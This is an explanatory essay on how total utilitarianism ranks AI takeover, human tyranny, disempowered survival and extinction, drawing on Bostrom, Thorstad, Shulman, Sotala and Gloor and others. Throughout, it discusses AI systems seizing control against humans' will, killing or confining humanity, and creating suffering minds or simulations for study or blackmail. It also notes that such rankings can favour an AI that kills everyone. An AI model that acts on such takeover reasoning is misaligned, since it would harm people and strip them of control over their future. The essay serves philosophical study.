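# How total utilitarianism ranks AI takeover, human tyranny, disempowerment and extinction

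## What total utilitarianism compares in an AI catastrophe

Total utilitarianism holds that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare, counting everyone equally. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used this idea to explain why human extinction would be so great a loss, because it would not only kill people but also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards.

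AI catastrophes are harder to rank. Suppose AI systems seize control of the world from humans. In one version, they kill everybody. In another, humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again have any say over where civilisation goes. A total utilitarian can't tell which is worse without also knowing what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe. She may agree with almost everyone else that the first version is worse, but depending on what the AI systems do, she may instead rank it above the second.

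### What goes into the sum

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, writes the theory as a comparison of two sums. Take two complete histories of the world, A and B, and add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in each. A is at least as good as B exactly when

w₁(A) + w₂(A) + … ≥ w₁(B) + w₂(B) + …

where w₁(A) is the lifetime welfare of the first individual in A, and so on through the population. A and B need not contain the same people, or even the same number of people. So there are two ways to improve an outcome: make existing people better off, or add people whose lives are good. An extra good life adds the same amount however many people there already are. If everyone now alive were to die, Mogensen observes, their deaths would account for only a very small part of the lost value, provided that our descendants would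 have been numerous and reasonably well off. (Nick Bostrom, among others, has tried to count them.)

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a textbook chapter that the philosopher Chappell wrote with others, explains that counting everyone equally means a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable regardless of who has it, when they live or what species they belong to. Someone born a million years from now counts as much as someone born yesterday, and a mouse's pain counts as much as a man's if the two pains are alike in intensity and duration. Many philosophers give some beings a higher moral status than others, but a standard total utilitarian does not. The sum includes the welfare of every moral patient, meaning any being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake, whether or not it is human. Whether AI systems can have welfare is disputed, but if some do, theirs also counts at full weight,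 and because software is easy to copy, there could be a great deal of AI welfare, good or bad.

Total utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Hedonists hold that it consists only of good conscious experience minus bad. Others hold the preference view, that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) illustrates the difference with the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives you a simulated life as pleasant as you like. If you were the last person alive, so that nobody else needed you, a hedonist would have to say that plugging in would make your life go better. Most people recoil from the idea, mainly because they want to do things and not merely experience doing them. On the preference view, fulfilling a desire counts whether or not you ever feel the satisfaction. For example, an author who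 wants people to read her novel after her death gets what she wanted if they do.

Hedonist and preference-satisfaction accounts of wellbeing seldom disagree about what helps people alive today, since money, health and education tend to be good on either account. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, expects this agreement to end once a civilisation can design its own inhabitants, because it could then make beings who are blissful and do nothing else, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. A civilisation of AI systems might be an extreme case of the second kind, since it could achieve its goals across galaxies without any conscious experience. For a hedonist, such a civilisation would have no value. Some of the philosophers Mogensen cites think that preferences without consciousness may be enough for moral status, and on their view it might have enormous value. Two total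 utilitarians could therefore agree on every physical fact about an AI takeover and still rank it at opposite ends.

### The outcomes on the list

"Extinction" can mean two things here. *Human extinction* is the end of humans and their descendants, where "descendants" should be read broadly. Mogensen imagines a future with no human bodies but billions of emulated minds, originally scanned from people and still psychologically much like us. It would be strange to call that extinction. *Total extinction* is the end of all intelligent life and machines that originated on Earth. An AI that kills every human and then goes on building causes human extinction but not total extinction.

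MacAskill defines extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it. This helps fix the zero point of a scale of value. But it means that nobody can say whether an AI takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction until they have decided whether the AI civilisation is morally valuable, which is the question in dispute. For comparing AI catastrophes, it is safer to define both kinds of extinction by who is left and settle the value afterwards.

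*AI takeover* means that AI systems seize decisive control from humans against their will. Humans may or may not survive it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three ways in which survivors might be disempowered. Domination means that they fall under the illegitimate power of AI systems. Incapacitation means that they lose the capacity to build decent everyday lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation.

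Humanity could be almost completely disenfranchised even if day-to-day life on Earth were excellent. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. This could happen because the AI systems care about humans a little, or because humans have weapons destructive enough that Earth isn't worth the fight.

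For a total utilitarian, disenfranchisement matters most because it determines who gets the resources. Domination and incapacitation also count, since they make the surviving humans worse off, but that harm is limited to one planet. Bales also gives a reason to expect disenfranchisement from some AI systems and not from others. A system whose only goal is to give sound advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for control of civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, has reason to take everything it can. Bales is sceptical of takeover and considers the arguments for its most radical forms speculative. If he is right about goals, though, the AI systems most likely to disenfranchise humanity are also the most likely to make some use of the stars' resources.

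*Disempowered survival* is the state in which humans live on but have permanently lost control over the long-run future. An AI takeover that leaves survivors is the obvious way this could happen. Bales mentions that it could also happen without a takeover, if people deploy AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer.

In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of the world. Everyone else loses power, much as they would in an AI takeover. In Bales's terms, this does not disenfranchise humanity, because even a dictator's whims are a human influence on how things go. A total utilitarian gives that distinction no weight in itself. She judges a dictator as she would an AI, by what they would do with the world's resources.

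### Shares and value per unit

A small formula keeps the comparisons straight. For each group that ends up controlling part of the reachable universe, multiply two numbers and then add the results:

V = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + …

Here r is the group's share of reachable resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. The net welfare that the group produces per unit of those resources is e, on a scale where the best feasible use scores 1 and a use that produces no net welfare scores 0. If suffering outweighs happiness, e is negative. Total extinction scores 0, provided nobody else uses the resources we leave behind.

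The numbers measure how much futures differ in value, as well as how they rank. MacAskill defines them using gambles, so a future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between extinction and the best feasible future. By "best feasible" he means roughly the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which is very good but short of perfect.

Adding up the groups in this way assumes that you can divide the universe into parcels and value each one separately. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in the same series, argues that you can do this on views where value is proportional to resources. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On these views, each sufficiently large parcel adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. Trade and specialisation could make two neighbouring parcels worth more together than apart, but Moorhouse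 and MacAskill assume that such effects level off at very large scales.

Since V multiplies share by quality, it is 0 if either is 0. An empire of a billion galaxies that produces no welfare therefore scores 0. A splendid society around a single star scores barely higher, and its exact score depends on how much of the universe is reachable. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the outer limit. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a light signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. That region holds less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently see, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it contains 20 billion galaxies and about 10²² stars.

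Treat each star system as an equal parcel, and the solar system's share is about 10⁻²². Now suppose that AI systems take everything else, and that humans keep the solar system and use it as well as anyone could. Write e(AI) for the value that the AI systems get from each unit. Then

V = 10⁻²² × 1 + (1 − 10⁻²²) × e(AI)

If the AI systems kill the humans and take the solar system as well, V is e(AI). Humanity's survival would add 10⁻²² × (1 − e(AI)) to V, which is at most 10⁻²² for any e(AI) between 0 and 1.

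| Outcome | Who uses the reachable resources | V |
|---|---|---|
| Total extinction | Nobody | 0 |
| AI takeover, no human survivors | AI systems | e(AI) |
| Disempowered survival, humans keep the solar system | AI systems, apart from one star | e(AI) plus about 10⁻²² |
| Human takeover | The ruler or ruling group | e(ruler) |
| Humans keep broadly shared control | Humanity at large | e(humanity) |

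If the same AI is in charge either way, human survival ranks slightly above human death, provided that the survivors use their star better than the AI would. When e(AI) is 0, both outcomes have almost the same value as total extinction. When e(AI) is −0.01, total extinction is better than either.

Uncomfortably, total utilitarianism can rank an AI that kills everyone above one that spares humanity. If the first goes on to achieve 0.02 of the value of the best possible use of the universe, and the second achieves only 0.01, the first outcome is better by as much value as 10²⁰ solar systems put to their best use. The billions of deaths count at full weight, but the value in the rest of the universe is far larger.

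The result depends little on the figure of 10²². Ord stresses that his limits assume the standard cosmological model, which he does not regard as settled, and ships slower than light would reach less than a signal does. But even if nobody ever gets beyond the Milky Way, the solar system's share is still only about two parts in a trillion, since an average galaxy has some 500 billion stars on Moorhouse and MacAskill's numbers. The result fails if nobody ever leaves the solar system, because the solar system would then contain all the reachable resources, and what happens to the people on Earth could decide the ranking.

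The usual arguments about AI and total utilitarianism also make a less obvious assumption, that all welfare lies on a single scale. Mogensen describes a variant, lexical total utilitarianism, that gives each life one score for higher goods and another for lower pleasures, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. Any life with some of the higher goods then outranks any number of lives with none. If humans had those goods and the AI systems had only simple pleasures, one planet of humans would outweigh a universe filled with those systems. Outcomes in which humans survive would then rank highest, whereas on a single scale human survival would barely change the total.

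### From a ranking to a decision

Ranking one outcome above another does not by itself imply that anyone should bring it about. *Types of Utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism to include the further claim that one ought always to promote overall well-being. Mogensen uses the name for the ranking alone and leaves open what else bears on what we should do. MacAskill also separates the ranking from the decision, allowing that special obligations to people now alive may count, and that a gamble with everyone's future might have the higher value and still be wrong to take.

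Someone who accepts the further claim needs more than the table above to decide what to do. Her actions can only make some outcomes likelier, so she has to weight each V by its probability. Her estimates of e for an AI that doesn't exist yet may be little better than guesses. Utilitarians also almost universally advise against using such calculations in everyday life, because people get them wrong. They recommend following familiar rules instead, including the rule against killing.

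## 1984 to 2013: Why disempowered survival came to rank close to extinction

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

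Parfit thought killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing the first 99%, because the survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants. With today's eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million deaths. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Suppose the survivors rebuild, and a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years. At a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ people. Killing the last 1% would then prevent over a million times as many lives as the 99% war ends.

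Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because of the lost happiness. People who think the mere sum of happiness matters little, and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world, would agree because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. An AI takeover with survivors could split these two groups. Comfortable people under AI rule could go on proving theorems and writing novels for a billion years, even if they could never build a just world on their own terms. Someone who cares mostly about such achievements has a reason to rank this outcome well above extinction. A totalist has a much weaker reason to do so, as the numbers below show.

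Most people don't share Parfit's view of the gaps. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They wanted to prevent extinction but generally did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, and reducing extinction risk came sixth, just behind law and order.

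The survivors of Parfit's 99% war would still control humanity's future. Disempowered survival might spare all eight billion people but take that control away from them, so a totalist has to compare it with the 100% war.

### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Parfit's billion years are all on Earth. Bostrom (2003) asked in *Astronomical Waste* what we lose by not settling the rest of the universe. He began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. He borrowed an estimate that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

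For readers who don't want to count simulated people, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around an average star, which gives 10²³ people and a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

This looks like an argument for haste, since settling the supercluster one second sooner would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay costs only the years of delay, while a failure to settle costs everything. To see the trade-off, let T be the number of years that a settled civilisation would last, and assume that it produces value at a steady rate. Delaying by d years loses d/T of the total. Cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point gains 1/100 of the total. The two are equal when

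d = T/100

Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if T is only one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million". The result doesn't depend on the number of lives per second, so it is the same without simulated minds, or with a thousand people around each star instead of ten billion. A total utilitarian should therefore care about safety far more than speed.

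All of this assumes that creating a happy person is a benefit, just as saving one is. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky argues both sides. For the utilitarian side, he supposes that 10¹⁸ people might one day live and gives that future a 1% chance. Cutting extinction risk by one part in a hundred million would then help 100 million people in expectation, whereas a very successful person might prevent 10,000 deaths today. For the other side, he argues that you don't benefit people by making them more likely to exist.

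Karnofsky's utilitarian half has a good reply. If miserable future lives count against the future and happy ones count for nothing, then each birth can make the future worse but not better, and we ought to welcome extinction. The other half can't find the flaw in this argument but feels tricked rather than persuaded. Karnofsky sympathises with both. If these were the only arguments, he would spend a sizable part of a billion dollars on reducing existential risk, but probably not most of it.

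The ranking of AI catastrophes depends heavily on whether extra lives count. If they count for nothing, extinction is bad mainly because it kills people. In 2003, Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years of life for each of six billion people, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. People living comfortably under AI rule would avoid nearly all of that loss, so disempowered survival would rank close to ordinary freedom and far above extinction. But Bostrom added that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, perhaps for billions of subjective years. If so, an AI that kept the rest of the universe to itself could deprive them of a lot, even on this view.

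Later writers have mostly dropped the part about delay. According to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the phrase now usually means the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed. That usage fits AI takeover well, because expansion can fail while many humans are still alive.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published a year before his paper on waste, defined existential risks broadly enough to include such failures. On his definition, an existential risk threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether a disaster is permanent matters more under this definition than how horrific it is. Bostrom judged, for example, that a Nazi-style world empire lasting ten years would be "endurable", because humanity could eventually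 recover from it.

He sorted the catastrophes into four kinds. In a *bang*, Earth's intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a *crunch*, humans survive but never develop into anything more advanced, for example because a world government with total surveillance bans further technology. In a *shriek*, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, evolution or competition gradually wears away the things we value.

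Bostrom put AI scenarios under two of these headings. One of the bangs is a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. One of the shrieks is a superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals. Another is a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and impose their values on the world.

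The calculator doesn't really fit his definition of a bang, since it causes human extinction but not total extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the website of the research group Forethought, similarly argues that even an AI revolution that killed every human would not end the civilisation that humans started. Classing the calculator with an asteroid strike makes sense only if what it does afterwards has no value.

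In 2013, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* revised the list to four classes of existential catastrophe. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In the third, flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is hopelessly and irreversibly flawed. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. A global tyranny counts as stagnation if it freezes technology, and as flawed realisation if it has mature technology but uses it for little that is good. How a tyrant would use the resources of space is a separate dispute. Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximise the chance of avoiding all four classes of catastrophe.

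It may seem strange to put a world with billions of living people in the same category as a world with none. The 2013 paper also contains the numbers that explain it. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That is the 10¹⁶ lives from the calculation above. For a settled universe, he gave a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a century each. Dividing one by the other gives

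10¹⁶ / 10³² = 10⁻¹⁶

If the difference in value between extinction and a settled universe were the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a billion years of good human life on Earth would be about 15 micrometres from extinction, less than the width of a hair. Its value would be about 10⁻¹⁶ of the settled universe's. With simulated minds included, Bostrom's lower bound for the settled universe rises to 10⁵² lives, and the ratio falls to 10⁻³⁶.

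The eight billion deaths are 8 × 10⁻²³ of the total, which on the same line is a distance smaller than an atom. They are also less than a millionth of the difference between extinction and a billion years on Earth, since most of that difference comes from people not yet born.

### Whether the AI uses the universe

The comparison so far assumes that nobody else uses the resources that humans lose. This would be true in some AI takeovers. For example, an AI might enforce a permanent ban on leaving Earth, perhaps because its makers gave it a badly worded instruction to keep people safe. If the survivors' lives are good, this outcome is better than extinction by 10¹⁶ lives. That is a tiny fraction of what humanity could have had, so "slightly better than extinction" is a fair summary. If the survivors' lives are worse than nothing, extinction is slightly better.

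An AI with larger ambitions would use the resources itself, and even if it created very little value per unit, the total would far outweigh anything the survivors add. Suppose the AI's civilisation produces one ten-billionth of the welfare that the best use of the universe would produce. That is a million times what the Earth-bound humans produce in a billion years. If it instead produces suffering at the same rate, the survivors' happiness offsets only a millionth of it.

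*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. The essay classes this as an existential catastrophe, which is right on its assumptions, but the verdict depends mostly on the assumption of near-zero value. If the AI's civilisation instead contained vast numbers of happy beings, a totalist would consider the outcome a far smaller catastrophe, even though the humans' situation would be the same. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that whether a world shaped by the owners of the first superintelligence counted as a shriek depended on their values. The close ranking of disempowered survival and extinction always depended on what else the future contained, which is easy to forget when both appear on one list of catastrophes.

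Humans could also survive but lose control of their future without any AI seizing power or planning to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because these institutions need people to function. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The firms that profit can also use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

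Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, maybe richer than now, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The difference is vital to the people involved but tiny in the total sum, because both outcomes leave the rest of the universe to AI-run systems. Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because humans could no longer direct resources towards ends of their choosing. But they measure how well a society is aligned by how far it gives humans what they want, whereas a totalist needs to know whether anybody's life goes well in the economy that replaces ours.

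### If the risk never goes away

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts a broadly totalist view for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic behind claims such as the one in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10¹⁶ lives multiplied by 10⁻⁸).

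Thorstad objects that the 10⁻⁸ refers to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. Humanity would need a risk of only about two in a million per century to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20%. The seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require making every century about a hundred thousand times safer, and nobody alive today can do that for the distant future. This is a strong objection to some estimates of what a donation can achieve. It weakens the ranking less, because the ranking compares outcomes and doesn't depend on how easily anyone can bring them about.

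His point about background risk goes deeper. If humanity survives one danger, it still faces all the others, so the future we lose in a catastrophe may not have been a billion years long. With a constant risk r per century and a steady population of N lives per century, the expected number of future lives over a long period is about N(1 − r)/r. Thorstad applies this to several well-known estimates, including two by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill for larger regions:

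| Region | Lives with no catastrophe | At 20% risk per century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

At a risk of 20%, the expected number of future lives for an Earth-bound humanity is four billion, half the number of people alive today. The deaths of those alive today, which were negligible before, are now the largest term in the sum.

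The Milky Way row still looks astronomical only because the model fills the galaxy with people from the start, a simplification Thorstad makes in his opponents' favour. People would first have to survive the journey. Suppose Bostrom's 10³² lives become available only after n centuries, with a 20% risk per century. Their expected number is then 0.8ⁿ × 10³², which drops below eight billion once n passes 228. In those 23,000 years, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cover 2,300 light-years, a small part of our galaxy, so nearly all of the 10³² lives would be out of reach.

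That leaves the nearest stars, where the result depends on how fast people settle them. If people set out in a thousand years, travel at a tenth of light speed and put a billion inhabitants around every star they pass, future people still outweigh those alive now. Thorstad thinks it more realistic that settlers would spend a thousand years filling one planet before moving five light-years to the next. At that pace and that level of risk, the eight billion people alive now outweigh everyone likely to come after them, and human extinction ranks far below a takeover that spares them.

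If an AI confined humans to Earth but kept them safe for a billion years, they would still have their 10¹⁶ lives. A totalist who believed in a permanent 20% risk would, oddly, have to prefer this captivity to freedom.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that people don't breed to fill the available space, whereas estimates like those in the table are based on how many people a region could hold. Fertility has been below replacement in most rich countries for decades. He cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe happens. The people alive now would then be more than a fifth of all present and future people, so their deaths would not be a negligible part of the loss.

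The usual reply to the worry about background risk is that we live in a *time of perils*, when risk is high because our technology has advanced faster than our wisdom. On this view, the risk will soon fall and stay low. If it stays at 20% per century for two more centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century, the expected number of future lives on Earth rises from four billion to about 4 × 10¹⁵, a million times as many. Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, and thinks it is the only clearly viable way for someone who believes that present risk is high to keep the stakes astronomical. But he considers the time of perils hypothesis a striking claim and doubts that it is true.

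For a totalist who goes by expected value, though, doubting the time of perils hypothesis isn't enough to restore a ranking in which present deaths dominate. If she gives it one chance in a thousand, she still expects 4 × 10¹² future lives on Earth alone, 500 times the present population. She would have to be almost certain that the danger never passes, or refuse to let small chances of enormous value decide the ranking. Some philosophers do refuse, but this requires a different rule for deciding under uncertainty.

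Thorstad's objections also apply much less clearly to an AI civilisation. He leaves catastrophes with survivors out of his models. The falling birth rates he cites are human ones, and he notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion would be far more likely to fill the space available to them. *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that such populations might also last, because digital agents can make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places and check that their goals haven't drifted. So background risk and low fertility may shrink the future humans would have had without shrinking the AI's. A smaller human future makes the survivors' lives count for much more in the comparison with extinction, but only if the AI does nothing with the universe.

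## 2012 to 2017: Whether an AI civilisation would contain welfare or suffering

An AI could fill the galaxies with factories and computers and still produce no welfare. The best-known image of this possibility is Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", from *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society far more technologically advanced than ours, containing structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on Earth, in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters morally.

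Such a society could come about without any AI seizing power. In a competitive economy of digital workers, those that spend time on friendship or art lose out to those that only work. If conscious thought turned out to be a slow or expensive way to work, competition would eliminate it too. An AI in sole control of the world would face no such competition, but it could produce the same outcome sooner if it had no experiences itself and saw no reason to build anything that did.

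In his earlier lists of catastrophes, Bostrom mainly considered whether Earth's intelligent life survives and what becomes of its potential. The uninhabited society has plenty of intelligence and may make fuller use of the stars than humans ever would. We can identify what is wrong with it only by asking whether anyone in it can feel.

### Empty, happy and miserable civilisations

If an AI civilisation contains no moral patients, e(AI) is 0 and a takeover ranks about level with total extinction. The takeover ranks above extinction if the civilisation contains AIs whose lives are good on balance, and below extinction if it contains more suffering than happiness. Matthew Barnett later argued that consciousness is common enough to make a civilisation without moral patients unlikely.

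A civilisation of miserable beings can rank as far below extinction as utopia ranks above it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that classical utilitarianism treats 10²⁰ miserable lives as being as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good.

A real civilisation would probably contain both welfare and suffering. Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculus in which a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life −1, and a life that never happens 0. A future is then worse than an empty one if the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones. A totalist would also count intensity, since one life of agony could outweigh several mildly pleasant ones. But a future with some suffering can still have a high total. If 99% of the minds around every star are happy and 1% are equally miserable, the total is 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of what it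 would be if everyone were happy. That 1% could still suffer vastly more than all the creatures in Earth's history combined. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome, and they think a classical utilitarian might accept it for the sake of the other 99%. She would never accept a future in which suffering outweighs happiness over all the lives that will ever be lived.

### Goals without experience

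A preference utilitarian, unlike a hedonist, may see value in a civilisation that achieves its goals without feeling anything. For example, an AI that feels nothing might want to enclose as many stars as possible in solar panels, and spend ten billion years doing so.

It is hard to know how much that would be worth. If one system runs the whole project, perhaps it counts as one individual with one enormous wish, and satisfying it adds little more than satisfying one person would. If the project has trillions of separate workers that each want the panels built, it could count as trillions of satisfied individuals. The two might do the same physical work and differ only in how the software is divided. A preference utilitarian could therefore put e(AI) close to 0 or very high, depending on how she counts minds. She also has to believe that something without experience can want things, rather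 than just behave as though it did.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without the capacity for subjective experience. The 50 who answered gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.7%. Several admitted that they had never thought about the question, and those who rejected the idea said very little about the sources of such welfare that philosophers have proposed, including desires, the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and goods such as knowledge. The 10% median is therefore weak evidence about whether such welfare is possible.

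Even so, giving a 10% chance to the view that welfare doesn't require experience is enough to affect the ranking. If the solar-panel civilisation would be worth 0.3 on that view, its expected value is 0.03, which is well above extinction. This calculation assumes that the two theories of welfare can share one scale, which is contentious.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered how good or bad a civilisation of conscious machines could be. He noted that little of the available energy now produces feeling, since the Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses, and nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems using far less energy. A civilisation could also design hardware to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which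 Shulman called *hedonium*, or as much pain, which he called *dolorium*.

A civilisation that spent even a modest share of its resources on either substance would produce so much pleasure or pain that a hedonist could ignore nearly everything else, including all the people and animals on its planets. The sum is then roughly

net welfare ≈ hH − dD

where h is the energy spent on hedonium and H is the pleasure it yields per joule, while d and D are the same quantities for dolorium.

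Shulman's default assumption was that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain (H = D). Both seem to need much the same machinery, such as awareness, memory and links to decision-making. The worst pains people know are probably stronger than the best pleasures, which Shulman thinks evolution explains. A fatal injury reduces an animal's number of offspring far more than a single mating increases it, so the injury may cause more pain than mating causes pleasure. Someone who designs a mind for maximum pleasure doesn't have to keep that imbalance.

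If Shulman is right, a hedonist should score a universe full of dolorium at −1, and should count the future as good as long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium. Shulman thought this might take only quite weak benevolence, or a few pleasure-seeking agents who turned themselves into hedonium for their own sake. An AI that cared only slightly about happiness, and spent 1% of its resources on hedonium while the rest produced nothing of value, would score 0.01.

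A reader objected in the comments on the post that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain might be easier to produce. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to injury, and that an artificial mind need not copy the connection. In a longer reply, Knutsson (2017) argued that even if the two substances took the same resources to run, hardware for pain might take fewer resources to make or be easier to make. If pain took a tenth of the resources that pleasure did overall, hedonium would need ten times as many resources as pain to balance it, and the worst universe would score −10. Symmetry is a sensible starting assumption while nobody knows how to build either substance, but a ranking shouldn't depend heavily on it.

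Another reader doubted that there would be much hedonium or dolorium, because groups that spend their resources on bliss would lose ground to groups that spend them on expansion. If powerful groups care about happiness, their rivals have a reason to threaten to create dolorium, so the two may become common or rare together.

That doubt is even stronger for an unaligned AI. If it has sole control and its goals have nothing to do with feelings, it has no reason to make hedonium or dolorium. The value of its civilisation would then depend on whatever feelings arise as by-products of its work.

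### Suffering in workers and simulations

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, drew attention to one such by-product, *suffering subroutines*, which are processes inside a larger system that can themselves suffer. Sotala and Gloor develop the idea. Evolution arrived at pain as a way to guide behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way. A superintelligence that needs huge numbers of worker robots or software agents might therefore build them to feel pain, if that made them work best. Humans have some empathy for one another because it helped our ancestors live in groups, but an AI with no equals would have no such reason to care how its workers felt.

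The workers might not get much happiness in return. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI running a command economy may have little use for play, even if it wants its workers to flee from danger.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside an AI's computations. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and delete them afterwards. It might also replay the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of animals, to estimate how often intelligence arises elsewhere. Or it might create suffering minds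 to blackmail someone who cares about them.

An AI could cause this suffering without wanting to, if it were indifferent or cared only about humans. Sotala and Gloor describe how even a classical utilitarian AI could do so. If it counted the lives lost with every second of delay, as Bostrom did in 2003, it might send out colonising robots that suffer rather than take the time to design ones that don't.

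They also think that an AI with almost the right values could do more harm than one with completely alien values. A nearly aligned AI would deliberately fill the universe with minds, while an alien one might have no interest in them. Any mistake the nearly aligned AI made about how those minds should live would be repeated everywhere. As an example of a mistaken value, they cite people in Victorian London who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from a flawed record of human opinion could decide that such concerns matter more than avoiding pain. A total utilitarian could therefore rank a nearly aligned AI below a completely alien one.

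These are good reasons to take the miserable case seriously, but they don't show that it is likely. Nobody knows whether pain is the best way to control a robot when the designer can choose any architecture, or how simple a process can be and still suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI will probably create a lot of suffering by accident. If suffering needs a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, the AI might create little. The by-products could also include pleasure, since a simulation of Earth's history would include people's enjoyment as well as their suffering.

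One hope is that artificial minds could run on what the philosopher David Pearce calls gradients of bliss, with greater and lesser pleasures guiding behaviour as pleasure and pain do in animals. Tomasik writes in *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness* that he is very confused about whether this is possible. Even if it is, he doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build minds this way.

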